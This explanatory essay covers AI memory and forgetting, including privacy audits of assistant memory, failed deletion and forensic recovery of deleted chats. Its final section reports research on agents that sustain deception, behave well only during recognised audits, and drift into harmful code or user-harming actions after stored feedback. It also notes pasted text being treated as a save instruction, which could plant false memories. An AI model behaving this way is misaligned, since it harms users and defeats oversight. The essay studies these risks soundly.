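# Forgetting in AI systems: the arguments over privacy, usefulness and oversight

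## What it means for an AI system to forget

Forgetting in an AI system is any loss of information, deliberate or accidental, from the system itself or from the records people keep about it. A developer can remove knowledge from a trained model. A user can delete an assistant's notes about them, or the notes can expire. A company can delete its logs. These losses matter more now that assistants such as ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to the next. Many also work as agents, taking actions for a person, such as placing an order or sending an email, based partly on what they have kept.

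Suppose a woman mentions a peanut allergy to her AI assistant, later regrets sharing medical details with a company, and asks the assistant to forget it. The assistant agrees. Months later she tells it to order lunch, and a dish with peanut sauce puts her in hospital. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) describes nearly this case and leaves open what went wrong. The assistant may have lost the fact, or it may have still had it and failed to look it up. Someone now has to find out which happened, and whether they can depends on what the provider kept.

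An AI system can also retain a fact after a user asks it to forget. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) gave ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget, but the fact reappeared in the next interaction. Ohrimenko also removed a sensitive fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and was assured that the assistant would not retain it. The fact reappeared because it was still in the chat history.

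### The four places where information sits

The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) locates a language model's memory in its weights, its context window and external storage. A discussion of oversight has to add a fourth place, the records that people keep about the system, which the AI may never read.

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that hold its general knowledge and skills. Loomba and Leong (2026) stress in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that talking to a model almost never changes its weights. The model seems to remember because the application sends it saved notes again with each message. But a sentence typed today could be used to train a later model, since OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on, according to its help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Removing that information would require retraining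 without the data or machine unlearning, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer holds the chosen information.

The context is the text a model can read while it produces its current answer: instructions, recent messages, results from tools, and notes the application has fetched. It has a fixed maximum size. When a session ends, the application stops supplying that text, so the model no longer has it. Applications can also remove text during a session. Some keep only the latest messages, and developers can clear old tool results before a prompt reaches the model, as Anthropic's *Context editing* describes.

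Long-running agents mostly rely on compaction, which replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the company's model, Claude, summarises the older turns and the summary replaces them. Developers can request this or set a length at which it happens automatically, and they can keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic also tells developers to write their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs.

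Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls the cumulative effect "summarization drift". Du's illustration is an agent told once never to call the production database directly. The instruction may survive one round of summary, but by the third it has probably gone. Du gives no measured rate for this loss. Facts that are repeated can persist. Ohrimenko gave a model only the last five messages of a conversation, and its eighth message still revealed where the user lived. The message stating this was no longer in view, but the fourth message had used the fact and kept it in the conversation. Shrinking the context is therefore a poor way to forget on purpose, since it can drop a vital instruction that rarely comes up and keep a secret that is often repeated.

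Stored memory consists of notes, summaries or files outside the weights that the AI can read in later sessions. Du describes it as a loop with two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x. The function R retrieves the entries that seem relevant from the memory M, and the model π chooses an action a based on those entries and its goals g. Then U updates the memory using the old memory, the input, the action, any feedback o from the environment and any reward r. An entry that R fails to retrieve has no influence on that action, even though it is still in M. Because U works from the old memory, a mistake or a secret in one entry can pass into the next.

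In practice, the model largely writes the notes itself. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes how this works in mem0, a widely known memory program. The software searches for old entries that resemble the new messages, shows both to a language model, and saves the facts or updates that the model writes. In one of the paper's runs, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 entries.

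Users seldom ask for these memories to be saved. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from donated ChatGPT histories and found that the system had created 96% of them without a request. Of the 65 participants with saved memories, 35% had health information in them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams detected requests by looking for words such as "remember" or "store", so they will have missed some indirect requests, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

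Records are logs and transcripts that let people or monitoring software inspect what a system did. The provider's software writes them routinely and keeps them for a retention window, the time between writing and deletion. When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from view immediately, and OpenAI permanently deletes it within 30 days, according to *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*. The exceptions are chats that OpenAI has already separated from the account and those it must keep for security or legal reasons. A saved chat can be both a record and stored memory, because a person can reread it and the assistant can draw on it later.

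| Place | How information gets in | How the AI reads it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training | Every answer draws on them | Retraining, machine unlearning |
| Context | The application supplies messages, notes and tool results | Directly, for the current answer | End of session, removal of old text, compaction |
| Stored memory | The AI, the user or background software saves notes | A search brings entries into the context | Expiry, deletion, overwriting |
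| Records | The provider's software logs events | Often not at all | End of the retention window, discarded logs |

### One allergy in four places

Suppose the woman with the allergy uses ChatGPT. Her message enters the context. The assistant saves a note that she cannot eat peanuts, the chat stays in her history, and the provider holds its own logs. If she has left the training setting on, the chat may also go into a later model's weights.

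Now she tries to make the assistant forget what she told it. Deleting the chat leaves the saved note, because OpenAI stores the two separately. If she deletes the note instead, the chat remains, and the assistant may consult it. A third control, "Don't mention this again", makes the assistant less likely to bring the subject up but deletes nothing. OpenAI advises removing both the note and the original chat, then checking the memory summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps, which might contain an email from an allergist. The company may still keep a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days. None of these steps changes a model that has already trained on the chat. Unlearning would have the opposite limitation. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that such methods work on a model's weights and do not reach the external stores where agents keep their memories.

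Stored memory also accumulates copies of the same information. Ameur and colleagues describe how a door code in one message is copied into a saved fact, a daily summary and a profile entry, and leaves traces in the search index and in backups. They also found that mem0's delete function writes the text of the deleted memory into a history table. In their main test, an attacker with every file and the current encryption keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion.

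Their remedy is to encrypt each memory under a key that depends on the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key then makes every memory derived from it, directly or indirectly, unreadable, and the attacker recovered nothing. However, this also destroys information that users did not ask to delete. If a memory draws on f turns and users delete a random share p of all turns, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. At a 1% deletion rate, a summary of 100 turns has roughly a 37% chance of surviving. In the experiments, deleting 1% of turns destroyed 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four turns at a time.

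Systems fail to forget even when the tester can only ask questions, a weaker assumption than an attacker who steals the entire storage. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 135 requests to forget to six memory systems running on three language models. No combination of system and model handled more than 1.5% of the requests correctly from end to end. Either simple trick questions drew out the information, or the system deleted far more than the user had asked.

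An assistant that cannot answer a question about a secret may not have forgotten it either. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted the messages that stated a secret, together with everything the system had derived from them. After the deletion, the assistant's own search in one system led it to the right answer 57% to 60% of the time, down from over 90%. But when the researchers gave the same model the surviving related messages directly, it worked out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases across five memory designs. For an allergy, these messages might include a pharmacy order for an adrenaline pen and a question about nut-free bakeries. The researchers deliberately planted about eight such messages per secret, so the percentages apply to facts that affect many parts of a person's life and would be too high for a passing remark.

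### Episodes, facts and skills

Psychologists classify memories by what they contain. In 1972 Endel Tulving separated episodic memory, for "personally experienced unique events", from semantic memory. Semantic memory at first meant the organised knowledge needed to use language and later meant knowledge of the world, a change Renoult and Rugg trace in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*. Remembering a trip to Paris is episodic, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France is semantic. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle.

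Each has a rough counterpart in AI. An agent's episodic memory is a dated entry about something it took part in, such as a tool call or a conversation. In Du's example, if a user corrects the date format three times, the agent may condense those episodes into a semantic note that this user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. For procedural memory, Du points to Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft and saves each routine that works as runnable code. A model's weights also hold general facts and skills. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn against relying on the analogy, because an agent's episodes are engineered records and deleting them is a policy choice that does not directly resemble biological forgetting.

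One part of the analogy carries over. In Tulving's original account, semantic memory keeps no record of how its contents were acquired. An agent's summary can likewise remain after the conversation behind it is gone. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's memory tended to condense passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. If a user then deletes the conversation, the diagnostic label remains, so the deletion does little for her privacy and makes it harder for anyone to check whether the label was ever right.

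### What the AI can use and what overseers can inspect

Whether an AI system still uses a piece of information is separate from whether people can find it, but arguments about forgetting often treat the two as the same. When ChatGPT stops using a deleted memory, OpenAI keeps the log for another month, so the assistant's overseers can still find the information. The reverse happens with weights, which shape every answer but offer the weakest support for auditing and deletion in the comparison by Han and colleagues. Compaction can have the same result, because OpenAI returns the compacted context to developers as an encrypted item that the model can continue from but a human reviewer cannot read.

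For the lunch order, an investigator needs to know what was in the context when the agent chose the dish. The current stored memory can't show this, because entries may have changed since then and the search may not have fetched an entry that existed. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources under an answer, but OpenAI cautions that they may not show every factor behind it. DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that explaining why an agent did something requires an accurate history of what it did. That history doesn't guarantee an explanation, because even a complete log might show only that the allergy was in the context and the agent ordered the dish anyway.

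DeChant would let users delete an agent's memories but bar the agent from editing them. Another option is to keep a record for investigators but withhold it from the agent, which addresses some worries about what agents do with their memories. This helps less with the woman's privacy, because a log that no AI reads still records her allergy, and someone can still steal or subpoena it.

The law requires some data minimisation and some auditing, but the two conflict. Data minimisation, as *FSFM* (2026) defines it, means collecting and storing only the personal data that a given purpose strictly requires. Auditing means examining evidence of what a system did, usually after the event, to judge whether it behaved as it should. Minimisation requires a purpose to be set in advance, but an auditor may not learn which entry mattered until after the accident.

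Frazier and Joseph ask whether an agent should remember everything unless told otherwise or start from "selective amnesia", which means deliberately forgetting chosen information and keeping the rest. People answer from four positions. Privacy advocates want personal information removed once it is no longer needed. Some safety researchers think a long memory makes an agent easier to corrupt and harder to control. Those most concerned with usefulness reply that forgetting makes an assistant worse at its job, sometimes dangerously so. People concerned with oversight object that forgetting destroys the evidence they would need to detect and explain misconduct. Some people hold more than one of these positions. DeChant, for example, argues that episodic memory would help an agent keep up a deception but would also help people monitor the agent.

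## The privacy case for forgetting

The argument that computers should forget predates chatbots. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a scholar of internet law and policy, made it most fully in *Delete: The Virtue of Forgetting in the Digital Age* (2009). He wrote that for humans, "forgetting has been the norm and remembering the exception", a line Herbert Burkert quotes in a review for the online journal Jotwell. Keeping records used to take effort, so people kept few. Cheap storage, easy search and global networks reversed that. In an earlier paper, *Useful Void* (2007), he gave the example of digital photos. People keep the bad ones along with the good because choosing which to delete takes too long.

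He expected this to harm people in two ways. As Blanchette, an information scholar at UCLA, summarises the book, organisations that hold lasting records about people gain power over them, and people who expect a careless remark to stay findable for decades begin to censor themselves. This self-censorship does harm even if nobody ever reads the record.

The other harm is to judgement, because forgetting lets people generalise from experience and drop what no longer matters. In Big Think's 2010 interview *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?*, Mayer-Schönberger described the few people who can recall every day of the past 30 years, down to what they had for breakfast. Many of them hate it, he said, because they keep reliving their bad decisions and struggle to make new decisions. He feared that complete digital records would do something similar to everyone, and would also make it harder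 to accept that other people change and leave people unable to forgive.

### Expiry dates for information

His remedy was to give information an expiry date. When someone saved a file, the software would prompt them for this date along with a name and location. The system would delete the file after that date. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Should Information Have an Expiration Date?* reports that he wanted the same prompt on Facebook and in cloud storage, and that users could change the date at any time. If a user shared the information with a company, the date would go with it, and the company could accept that condition or decline the transaction. He would have exempted court records, government information and journalism. He cared about the prompt as much as the deletion, because it would make people think about how long information is worth keeping.

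One objection is that people will delete things they later need. Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell argued in *Total Recall*, published the same year, that people should record nearly everything, so that doctors would have detailed histories of a patient's diet and vital signs and new employees could search what their predecessors knew. In reply, Mayer-Schönberger told Big Think that people have always forgotten most of what happened to them, and have sometimes remembered the wrong things. He is right, but he concedes the loss without showing that it is small.

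Mayer-Schönberger wanted individuals to choose the dates, with no role for governments or online services. He thought many companies would welcome this, because Amazon, for example, gains little from knowing what a customer wanted 15 months ago. AI companies have not behaved as he expected. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until they are deleted by the user or, in a workplace account, under the employer's retention policy. He conceded in the same interview that many people will choose convenience now over protection from a distant danger. This counts against any scheme whose protection depends on users answering a prompt carefully.

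Other critics agreed about the problem but disliked the proposed solution. Parsons, in a review of *Delete*, agreed that people need to get much better at deleting data but thought it badly mistaken to legislate forgetting into every file format and operating system. A review for records managers, also titled *Delete*, predicted that some of them would be annoyed to see retention schedules, which they had used for years, presented as a new idea. According to Burkert's review, Mayer-Schönberger answers such complaints by offering expiry dates as one measure among several. The book also considers withholding information, stronger privacy law and technical controls like those on copyrighted music, among other alternatives, and finds each inadequate alone.

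Blanchette disputed the premise that people will soon live with perfect memory, since digital records also decay as file formats become obsolete and hard drives fail. This is a good reply to Bell and Gemmell, who promised permanence. It weakens the privacy argument less, because people don't choose which records they lose, and someone can lose their wedding photos while an embarrassing post stays online.

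### Memories that the user never chose to save

An expiry date works only if people know they are saving something. Assistants save things on their own, and the best evidence of what they save comes from Dash and colleagues. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and most lived in Europe or the United States. The participants used their legal right to a copy of their personal data to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then donated them. Because these histories log every use of ChatGPT's memory tool, the researchers could match each of the 2,050 saved entries to the message that triggered it. They detected no request to save for 96% of the entries, so users almost never had the moment of choice that Mayer-Schönberger wanted.

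The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, classify the entries. It found personal data, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines it, in 28% of them, and data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, in 7%. But 91% of participants had at least one entry with personal data and 54% had at least one with specially protected data, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. The legal labels are rough, since GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries.

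Agreement on whether an entry described the user's mind was much higher, at 93%. By this measure, 52% of entries held psychological information. Nearly three-quarters of those recorded a desire, such as a goal or a preference, and 14% recorded an emotion. One entry described the user as afraid of failure, especially when making big career decisions. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT stores lasting traits more than passing moods because holding a coherent conversation over months depends on them. An advertiser, by comparison, needs only a broad category of interests.

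The study only partly supports another claim privacy advocates often make, that assistants infer things their users never stated. GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memory entries restated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% followed logically from it, and 9% had weak support or none. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some entries were rated low because the judging model couldn't see a file the participant had uploaded. So at most about a quarter of the entries went beyond the user's own words.

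The stronger complaint is about accurate memories. A person might mention a fear of failure to get help with a job application, and the assistant then keeps it for any later purpose. An assistant can also infer private information that it hasn't saved. The *MemCut* experiments showed that a model can work out a deleted secret from the ordinary messages around it. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* warns that agents might notice, for example, that someone spends more impulsively when their calendar is full. The user may never have noticed this pattern, so they could hardly have chosen whether to disclose it.

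### One store for a whole life

Many privacy problems come from combining facts that were harmless separately. Agents routinely do this, especially now that standards such as the Model Context Protocol let them connect to a person's calendar, email and files. In New America's example, a user asks an assistant to find a physical therapist and later applies for disability accommodations. The agent then draws on the earlier request to recommend insurance coverage. The user might be grateful, but they didn't ask the agent to connect the two, and it can also pass the health detail to an unrelated service that shouldn't have it.

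People normally keep personal information separate by telling different parts of it to different people. Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, observes that a person is known differently in each relationship and that hardly anyone knows another person for a whole lifetime, which limits the influence any one of them can have. Abhisek Dash, lead author on the ChatGPT study, made a similar point to Gizmodo, repeated in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026). He said the same system now acts as adviser, friend, doctor and lawyer, so "it has information on everything".

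Companies can restore some of these boundaries without deleting anything. Ireri praises the project memories that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, which keep one project's conversations from influencing the rest. This separation helps only people who sort their conversations into projects.

Collecting everything in one place also means that it can all be exposed at once. A thief who wanted someone's medical, financial and romantic history once had to break into several places, but a breach of an assistant's memory could expose all three. Cloud providers also routinely log requests and responses, as Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues point out in *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, and can hand them over to the authorities under a subpoena, a warrant or a national security order. Encrypted messaging doesn't prevent this, because an agent has to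 read a message in plain text to summarise it or act on it.

Taking over someone's account may be the easiest route, because the assistant will summarise years of conversations for the intruder. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested how much such a summary reveals, as part of the broadest audit so far of memory in commercial assistants. They invented two people and gave each about 83 personal facts, from a blood type to a criminal record, choosing rare values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. They then created accounts for both on the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and ran about 3,800 sessions over June and July 2026. The invented users mentioned the facts while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as writing an email, and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

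To test saved memory alone, the researchers deleted the chat history but left the memory in place. When asked a general question about what it remembered, ChatGPT gave 26 of the 83 facts and Replika gave 35. Specific questions about each fact revealed more. ChatGPT had kept 67 facts, or 80.7%, counting everything it displayed or disclosed under direct questioning. By the same measure, Claude had kept the fewest, at 31.3%, though these included every financial detail.

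The assistants' memory pages showed much less than this. ChatGPT's displayed 39.8% of the facts, and specific questions revealed a further 31.3% of the total. Gemini's and Copilot's displayed none. Across the five assistants, the average gap between what the memory page showed and what specific questions revealed was 21.2 percentage points. OpenAI warns users that the memory summary leaves things out, but users can't correct or delete entries they don't know about.

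An agent can also expose its memory by accident. Gemini was the only one of the five that would send an email by itself during the tests. When Jarin and colleagues prompted it to write to an outside recipient, 59 of the 83 facts appeared in at least one email, although nobody had mentioned them in that conversation. The leaked facts included a home address, a mother's maiden name and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. The overall leakage rate was 31.9%. The researchers wrote the prompts to test whether this could happen, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

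Ordinary copying and pasting made the assistants keep more. In a second set of chats, the invented users pasted in emails or documents containing words such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite. The share Copilot stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1%, and Claude, which had previously kept no identifiers such as phone numbers, kept half of them. The assistants had treated a phrase inside the pasted text as an instruction to save. An attacker could exploit the same confusion to plant false memories.

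### Memory and persuasion

A company that knows what a person wants and fears may also find it easier to influence them. Ireri argues that memory allows deeper personalisation, that personalisation makes a message more persuasive, and that an assistant that remembers more can therefore steer its user more effectively. Ireri's evidence comes from three experiments and concerns the second of these claims.

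In 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a well-known experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. A language model inferred each poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from about 100 of their posts and comments, and the researchers used this profile to tailor replies. In the preliminary results, the personalised AI messages were up to six times more persuasive than those written by humans. The forum's members did not know they were part of an experiment, and after they protested, the researchers decided not to publish.

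The sixfold figure is weaker evidence for Ireri's argument than it looks. It compares personalised messages from an AI with messages from people, so it combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage the AI would have without it. Ireri's other two experiments test personalisation more directly. In a randomised trial of online debates, giving a model personal information about its opponent significantly raised the chance that the opponent would come to agree. In the other, messages that ChatGPT tailored to the reader, partly by personality type, were more influential than messages it hadn't tailored.

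None of the three experiments used an assistant's real memory of a user. Ireri expects months of confidences to have a larger effect than a few demographic facts. That is plausible, particularly since the most common psychological entries in the ChatGPT study were about what people want. An entry about someone's fear of failing in their career would be useful to anyone selling career coaching. But extra detail might add little once a persuader knows the basics, and these experiments can't show which is right.

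Ireri also cites the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that the memory feature stored intimate details about him and built a psychological profile that kept him engaged. Ireri cautions that a causal link between memory features and such harm is hard to establish.

Forgetting would remove only some of this power. The Zurich team used public posts, which remain after an assistant's memory is deleted, and a model can infer a good deal about someone from the current conversation. But deleting stored memory does give an assistant less information to use each time it tries to persuade someone, and it prevents the assistant from using something they confided at a bad moment a year ago.

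### What survives deletion

These arguments all assume that deletion works. Jarin and colleagues tested this by deleting the chat history and saved memories through each assistant's controls. In Gemini, the option to delete all memories was missing, so they followed Google's alternative instructions. They then waited 48 hours and asked about each fact again.

| Assistant | Direct questions still answered after deletion: facts from ordinary chats | Same, for facts from pasted text |
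|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Before the saved memories were deleted, the same questions had retrieved facts from ordinary chats 35.0% of the time with ChatGPT, 24.8% with Copilot and 10.1% with Claude. Deletion therefore cut the success rate almost to zero for Claude, by about a quarter for ChatGPT, and hardly at all for Copilot. For pasted text, however, Copilot's rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Nothing in the design obviously explains this difference, and it would be unwise to rank the companies on these numbers because the test used only two invented people.

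Some correct answers may have been guesses. Using rare values guards well against this for a disease such as ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT still revealed after deletion, but less well for something like alcohol use. The more serious limitation is that the audit waited only 48 hours after deletion. OpenAI tells users that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, and it allows itself 30 days. The audit shows that an assistant may go on using deleted information for at least two days, but checking whether OpenAI keeps its promise would require repeating the test after the 30 days.

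Deletion fails mostly because the delete command misses copies in summaries, profiles, search indexes and backups. If the software didn't record which summaries came from which conversation, it can't identify the ones to delete along with that conversation.

Deleting data from ChatGPT can take a user several separate steps. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the service can save a file separately from the chat it was uploaded in, so deleting the chat leaves the file in the user's library. OpenAI tells business customers that backups may hold a deleted library file for up to 30 more days. Files in a project stay until the user deletes the file or the project, and files uploaded as knowledge for a custom version of ChatGPT stay until that version is deleted. A temporary chat doesn't appear in the user's history unless she saves it, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up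 to 30 days for safety purposes.

Deleted memories can also come back. ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" control deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but not past chats. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, which could include the information the user deleted.

A court order can override a company's deletion policy. In June 2025, a post in the discussion *How Long Does ChatGPT Remember My Data?* on OpenAI's user forum warned that a court order required the company to keep consumer chats indefinitely, even after users deleted them. The current rules again set a 30-day limit for deletion, with an exception for legal obligations, so a similar order could still preserve a deleted chat if it came within those 30 days.

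Some people choose assistants that run on their own phone because this avoids leaving copies of their chats with a company. A study by Xu and colleagues at Georgia Tech shows that deletion can fail on the phone too. They began with Iris, an Android app whose makers advertise its privacy. Starting a new chat in Iris erased the previous one and left no log of it in the phone's storage. But when the researchers copied the app's working memory, they found the erased conversation in it.

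The deleted text was still there in two forms. One was a list of tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text, which the researchers could convert straight back into words. The other was the key-value cache, where a model stores the results of its calculations on text it has already read so that it needn't repeat them. On deletion, Iris had discarded only its reference to the cache's location, so the contents would stay until the app overwrote them.

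Xu and colleagues then built a tool, ORISA, to recover such conversations from the phone's memory, and tested it on 10 apps running three models at two context sizes, for a total of 60 configurations. It recovered every token that was still in the model's context when the user deleted the chat. It also recovered 32.6% of the tokens that the model could no longer read because they had dropped out of its context when the conversation grew too long.

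ORISA can also load the recovered cache into a new session, so an investigator can question the model as if the chat had never ended. The researchers put an average of 94 invented facts into each conversation, of which 27 were still in the context at the end. The revived sessions, which had a larger context, reproduced 46. In another test, of 450 questions, the revived sessions scored exactly as the originals had, including their mistakes. Both made up answers to 26 of 150 questions about facts that nobody had supplied. The researchers conclude that investigators can treat the answers as credible evidence of what the original session would have said. This is only partly reassuring for the phone's owner, because a model questioned about her deleted conversation can make up details that she never typed.

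The method works only if investigators have the phone and a way to copy its working memory, and if the app is still running and hasn't overwritten the old chat. An owner who closes the app properly or restarts the phone is much safer. The experiments don't cover cloud assistants, whose caches sit on company servers where neither the user nor an outside researcher can inspect them.

### Whether the delete button misleads

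If deletion is this unreliable, a delete button might do more harm than having none. A user who trusts it may confide things she would otherwise have kept to herself, and a thief or a court could still find the copies. On this view, companies should stop presenting deletion as reliable and tell people plainly not to type anything they wouldn't want kept. OpenAI has given similar advice, telling users with memory switched on to avoid entering information they wouldn't want remembered. Neither Dash and colleagues nor Jarin and colleagues measured whether people confide more because the button exists, and the question remains open.

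Mayer-Schönberger had already considered withholding information, which he called "digital abstinence". He objected that people would have to give up much of what makes a service useful. It would also lead to the harm he most wanted to prevent, which is that people censor themselves when they expect everything to last. Someone frightened by a symptom or unhappy in a marriage may have good reason to ask an assistant about it, and she would lose that help if she kept quiet to protect her privacy.

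Defenders of deletion therefore reply that the delete button should work as users expect. Jarin and colleagues ask regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that the assistant can no longer retrieve the deleted information or use it in its answers and actions. They also want companies to show users everything that could influence the assistant's later behaviour, and regulators to encourage systems that remember only with permission. Outsiders can test functional deletion by questioning the assistant, as Jarin and colleagues did in their audit. The near-zero results for Claude and Gemini on facts from ordinary chats suggest that companies could meet this standard, although both assistants had stored much less than ChatGPT to begin with.

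But functional deletion limits only what the AI can use, and a subpoena can still reach a log or backup that the AI never reads. To protect the user from that, the company also has to destroy those copies and tell her how long it will take. Mayer-Schönberger's expiry date would help if it applied to every copy, so that a summary couldn't outlast the conversation it came from.

A company can also avoid the problem by collecting less. Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite users' questions before they are sent, so that the questions reveal nothing about them. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. Over 94% of the rewritten questions prevented the assistant from linking the sensitive detail to the user, leaving nothing to delete afterwards. The researchers judged usefulness by how closely each new question matched the original's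 meaning, but did not test whether the answers were as good. If a question doesn't reveal who is trying to quit, the assistant can't take that person's health or previous attempts into account.

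## The case that an agent's memory makes it less safe

Some safety researchers would limit what an agent remembers even if nobody's privacy were at stake. Developers test a model before release, but an agent's stored memory keeps changing afterwards, and its behaviour can change with it. DeChant, a computer scientist at Columbia University, raised this concern in January 2025, when few agents could remember much. He writes about episodic memory, a term that some psychologists reserve for people, who can consciously relive their past. His argument requires only that an agent can remember what happened together with where and when. Scrub jays seem to have this ability, since they act as if they remember what food they hid, where and when.

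### Four risks

DeChant argues that episodic memory would let an agent sustain a deception for weeks, because it could keep track of what it has done and what it has told people about it. Simpler lies, such as denying every accusation, don't require memory. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressed GPT-4 to commit an illegal act in a simulation. The model engaged in strategic deception about three times as often with a scratchpad, a space for writing out its reasoning, as without one.

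That result is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4 is several generations old. A scratchpad for reasoning within one task is also very different from a memory of last month, so the experiment may show only that a model deceives more when it can think first. The newer experiments described below measure unsafe actions, flattery and cheating, and none tests a deception kept up over many sessions. The argument therefore rests mainly on its logic, which is plausible because an agent that can't remember its lies will probably contradict them sooner or later.

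Memory also lets an agent keep things its user would rather it forgot. One member of a household might use a robot's memories to spy on the others, or a government might search agents' memories for signs of forbidden political organising. The harm in these cases is mainly to privacy.

A less familiar risk is that an agent will use its memories in ways nobody expected. Some psychologists think that people plan by recombining pieces of past events, and DeChant expects capable agents to do something similar. Developers can't know before release what an agent will experience, because that depends on the people and other agents it meets. They also can't foresee which memories it will use for a new task. In his example, a household robot watches its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When the owner later asks for cookies, the robot tries to do the same, without understanding that it needs the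 neighbour's permission to enter.

Memories could weaken an agent's safety training as well. Language models learn from examples in their context, and researchers have found that several hundred examples of bad behaviour can override a model's safeguards. Retrieved memories also enter the context, and a search might retrieve a harmful set of them by accident or because an attacker has manipulated it.

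Finally, memory would improve an agent's situational awareness, which is its understanding of its own circumstances, including whether people are testing it. An agent that remembered earlier safety audits could learn when they happen and what they cover, then behave well only during them. This awareness is dangerous only if the agent has bad goals or works for someone who does, and otherwise it makes the agent better at its job.

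### What people gain from an agent's memory

DeChant doesn't conclude that agents should have no memory, partly because he thinks people can control memories unusually well. Researchers can't reliably remove knowledge from a model's weights, and an agent with internet access can look up almost anything its developers left out, including instructions for new skills. But nobody publishes an agent's own history, so he argues that it is the easiest kind of information to keep from the agent if people store it separately and decide when the agent may read it.

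This argument is convincing for a record of past audits, which few people would have. It is less convincing for an agent that works in someone's email and files, because the agent can read the traces it leaves there, including its sent messages. It might reconstruct much of its past from those traces, as models reconstructed deleted secrets in the *MemCut* experiments.

Memory can also help people supervise an agent. Nobody can watch everything an agent does while it runs a power grid or advises patients, so people will have to ask about it afterwards. Memories they can search and query may be more useful for this than simple activity logs. To explain a decision, the memories would need to include what the agent perceived and its goals at the time. A government could inspect them to check that the buyer of an exported system was using it only for peaceful purposes. People could also steer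 an agent by changing its memories, for example by adding a memory of an episode that went badly, as a warning.

Most of these benefits would survive if people kept the memories from the agent, but the warnings would then be useless.

### How memories change an agent's conduct

DeChant asked for experiments that compare models with and without memory, and researchers have since run many. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed the same throughout. The agent spent three rounds solving ordinary programming problems and summarising the strategies that worked. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

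In another experiment, the researchers wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback they had earned. They gave each history, along with a new request, to seven leading models of the time. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, by repeating whatever had earned good feedback before. They never did so without the histories. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths to a user who had a gunshot wound.

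The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety was steady until round 60, then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. This was a single simulation with an older model, so it shows that one incident can make an agent unsafe, but not how often that happens. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports a more gradual change. In agents whose memory already held misleading entries, the average rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 71.6% to 87.8% over three rounds when users gave biased feedback. Without that feedback, the rate showed no clear upward trend.

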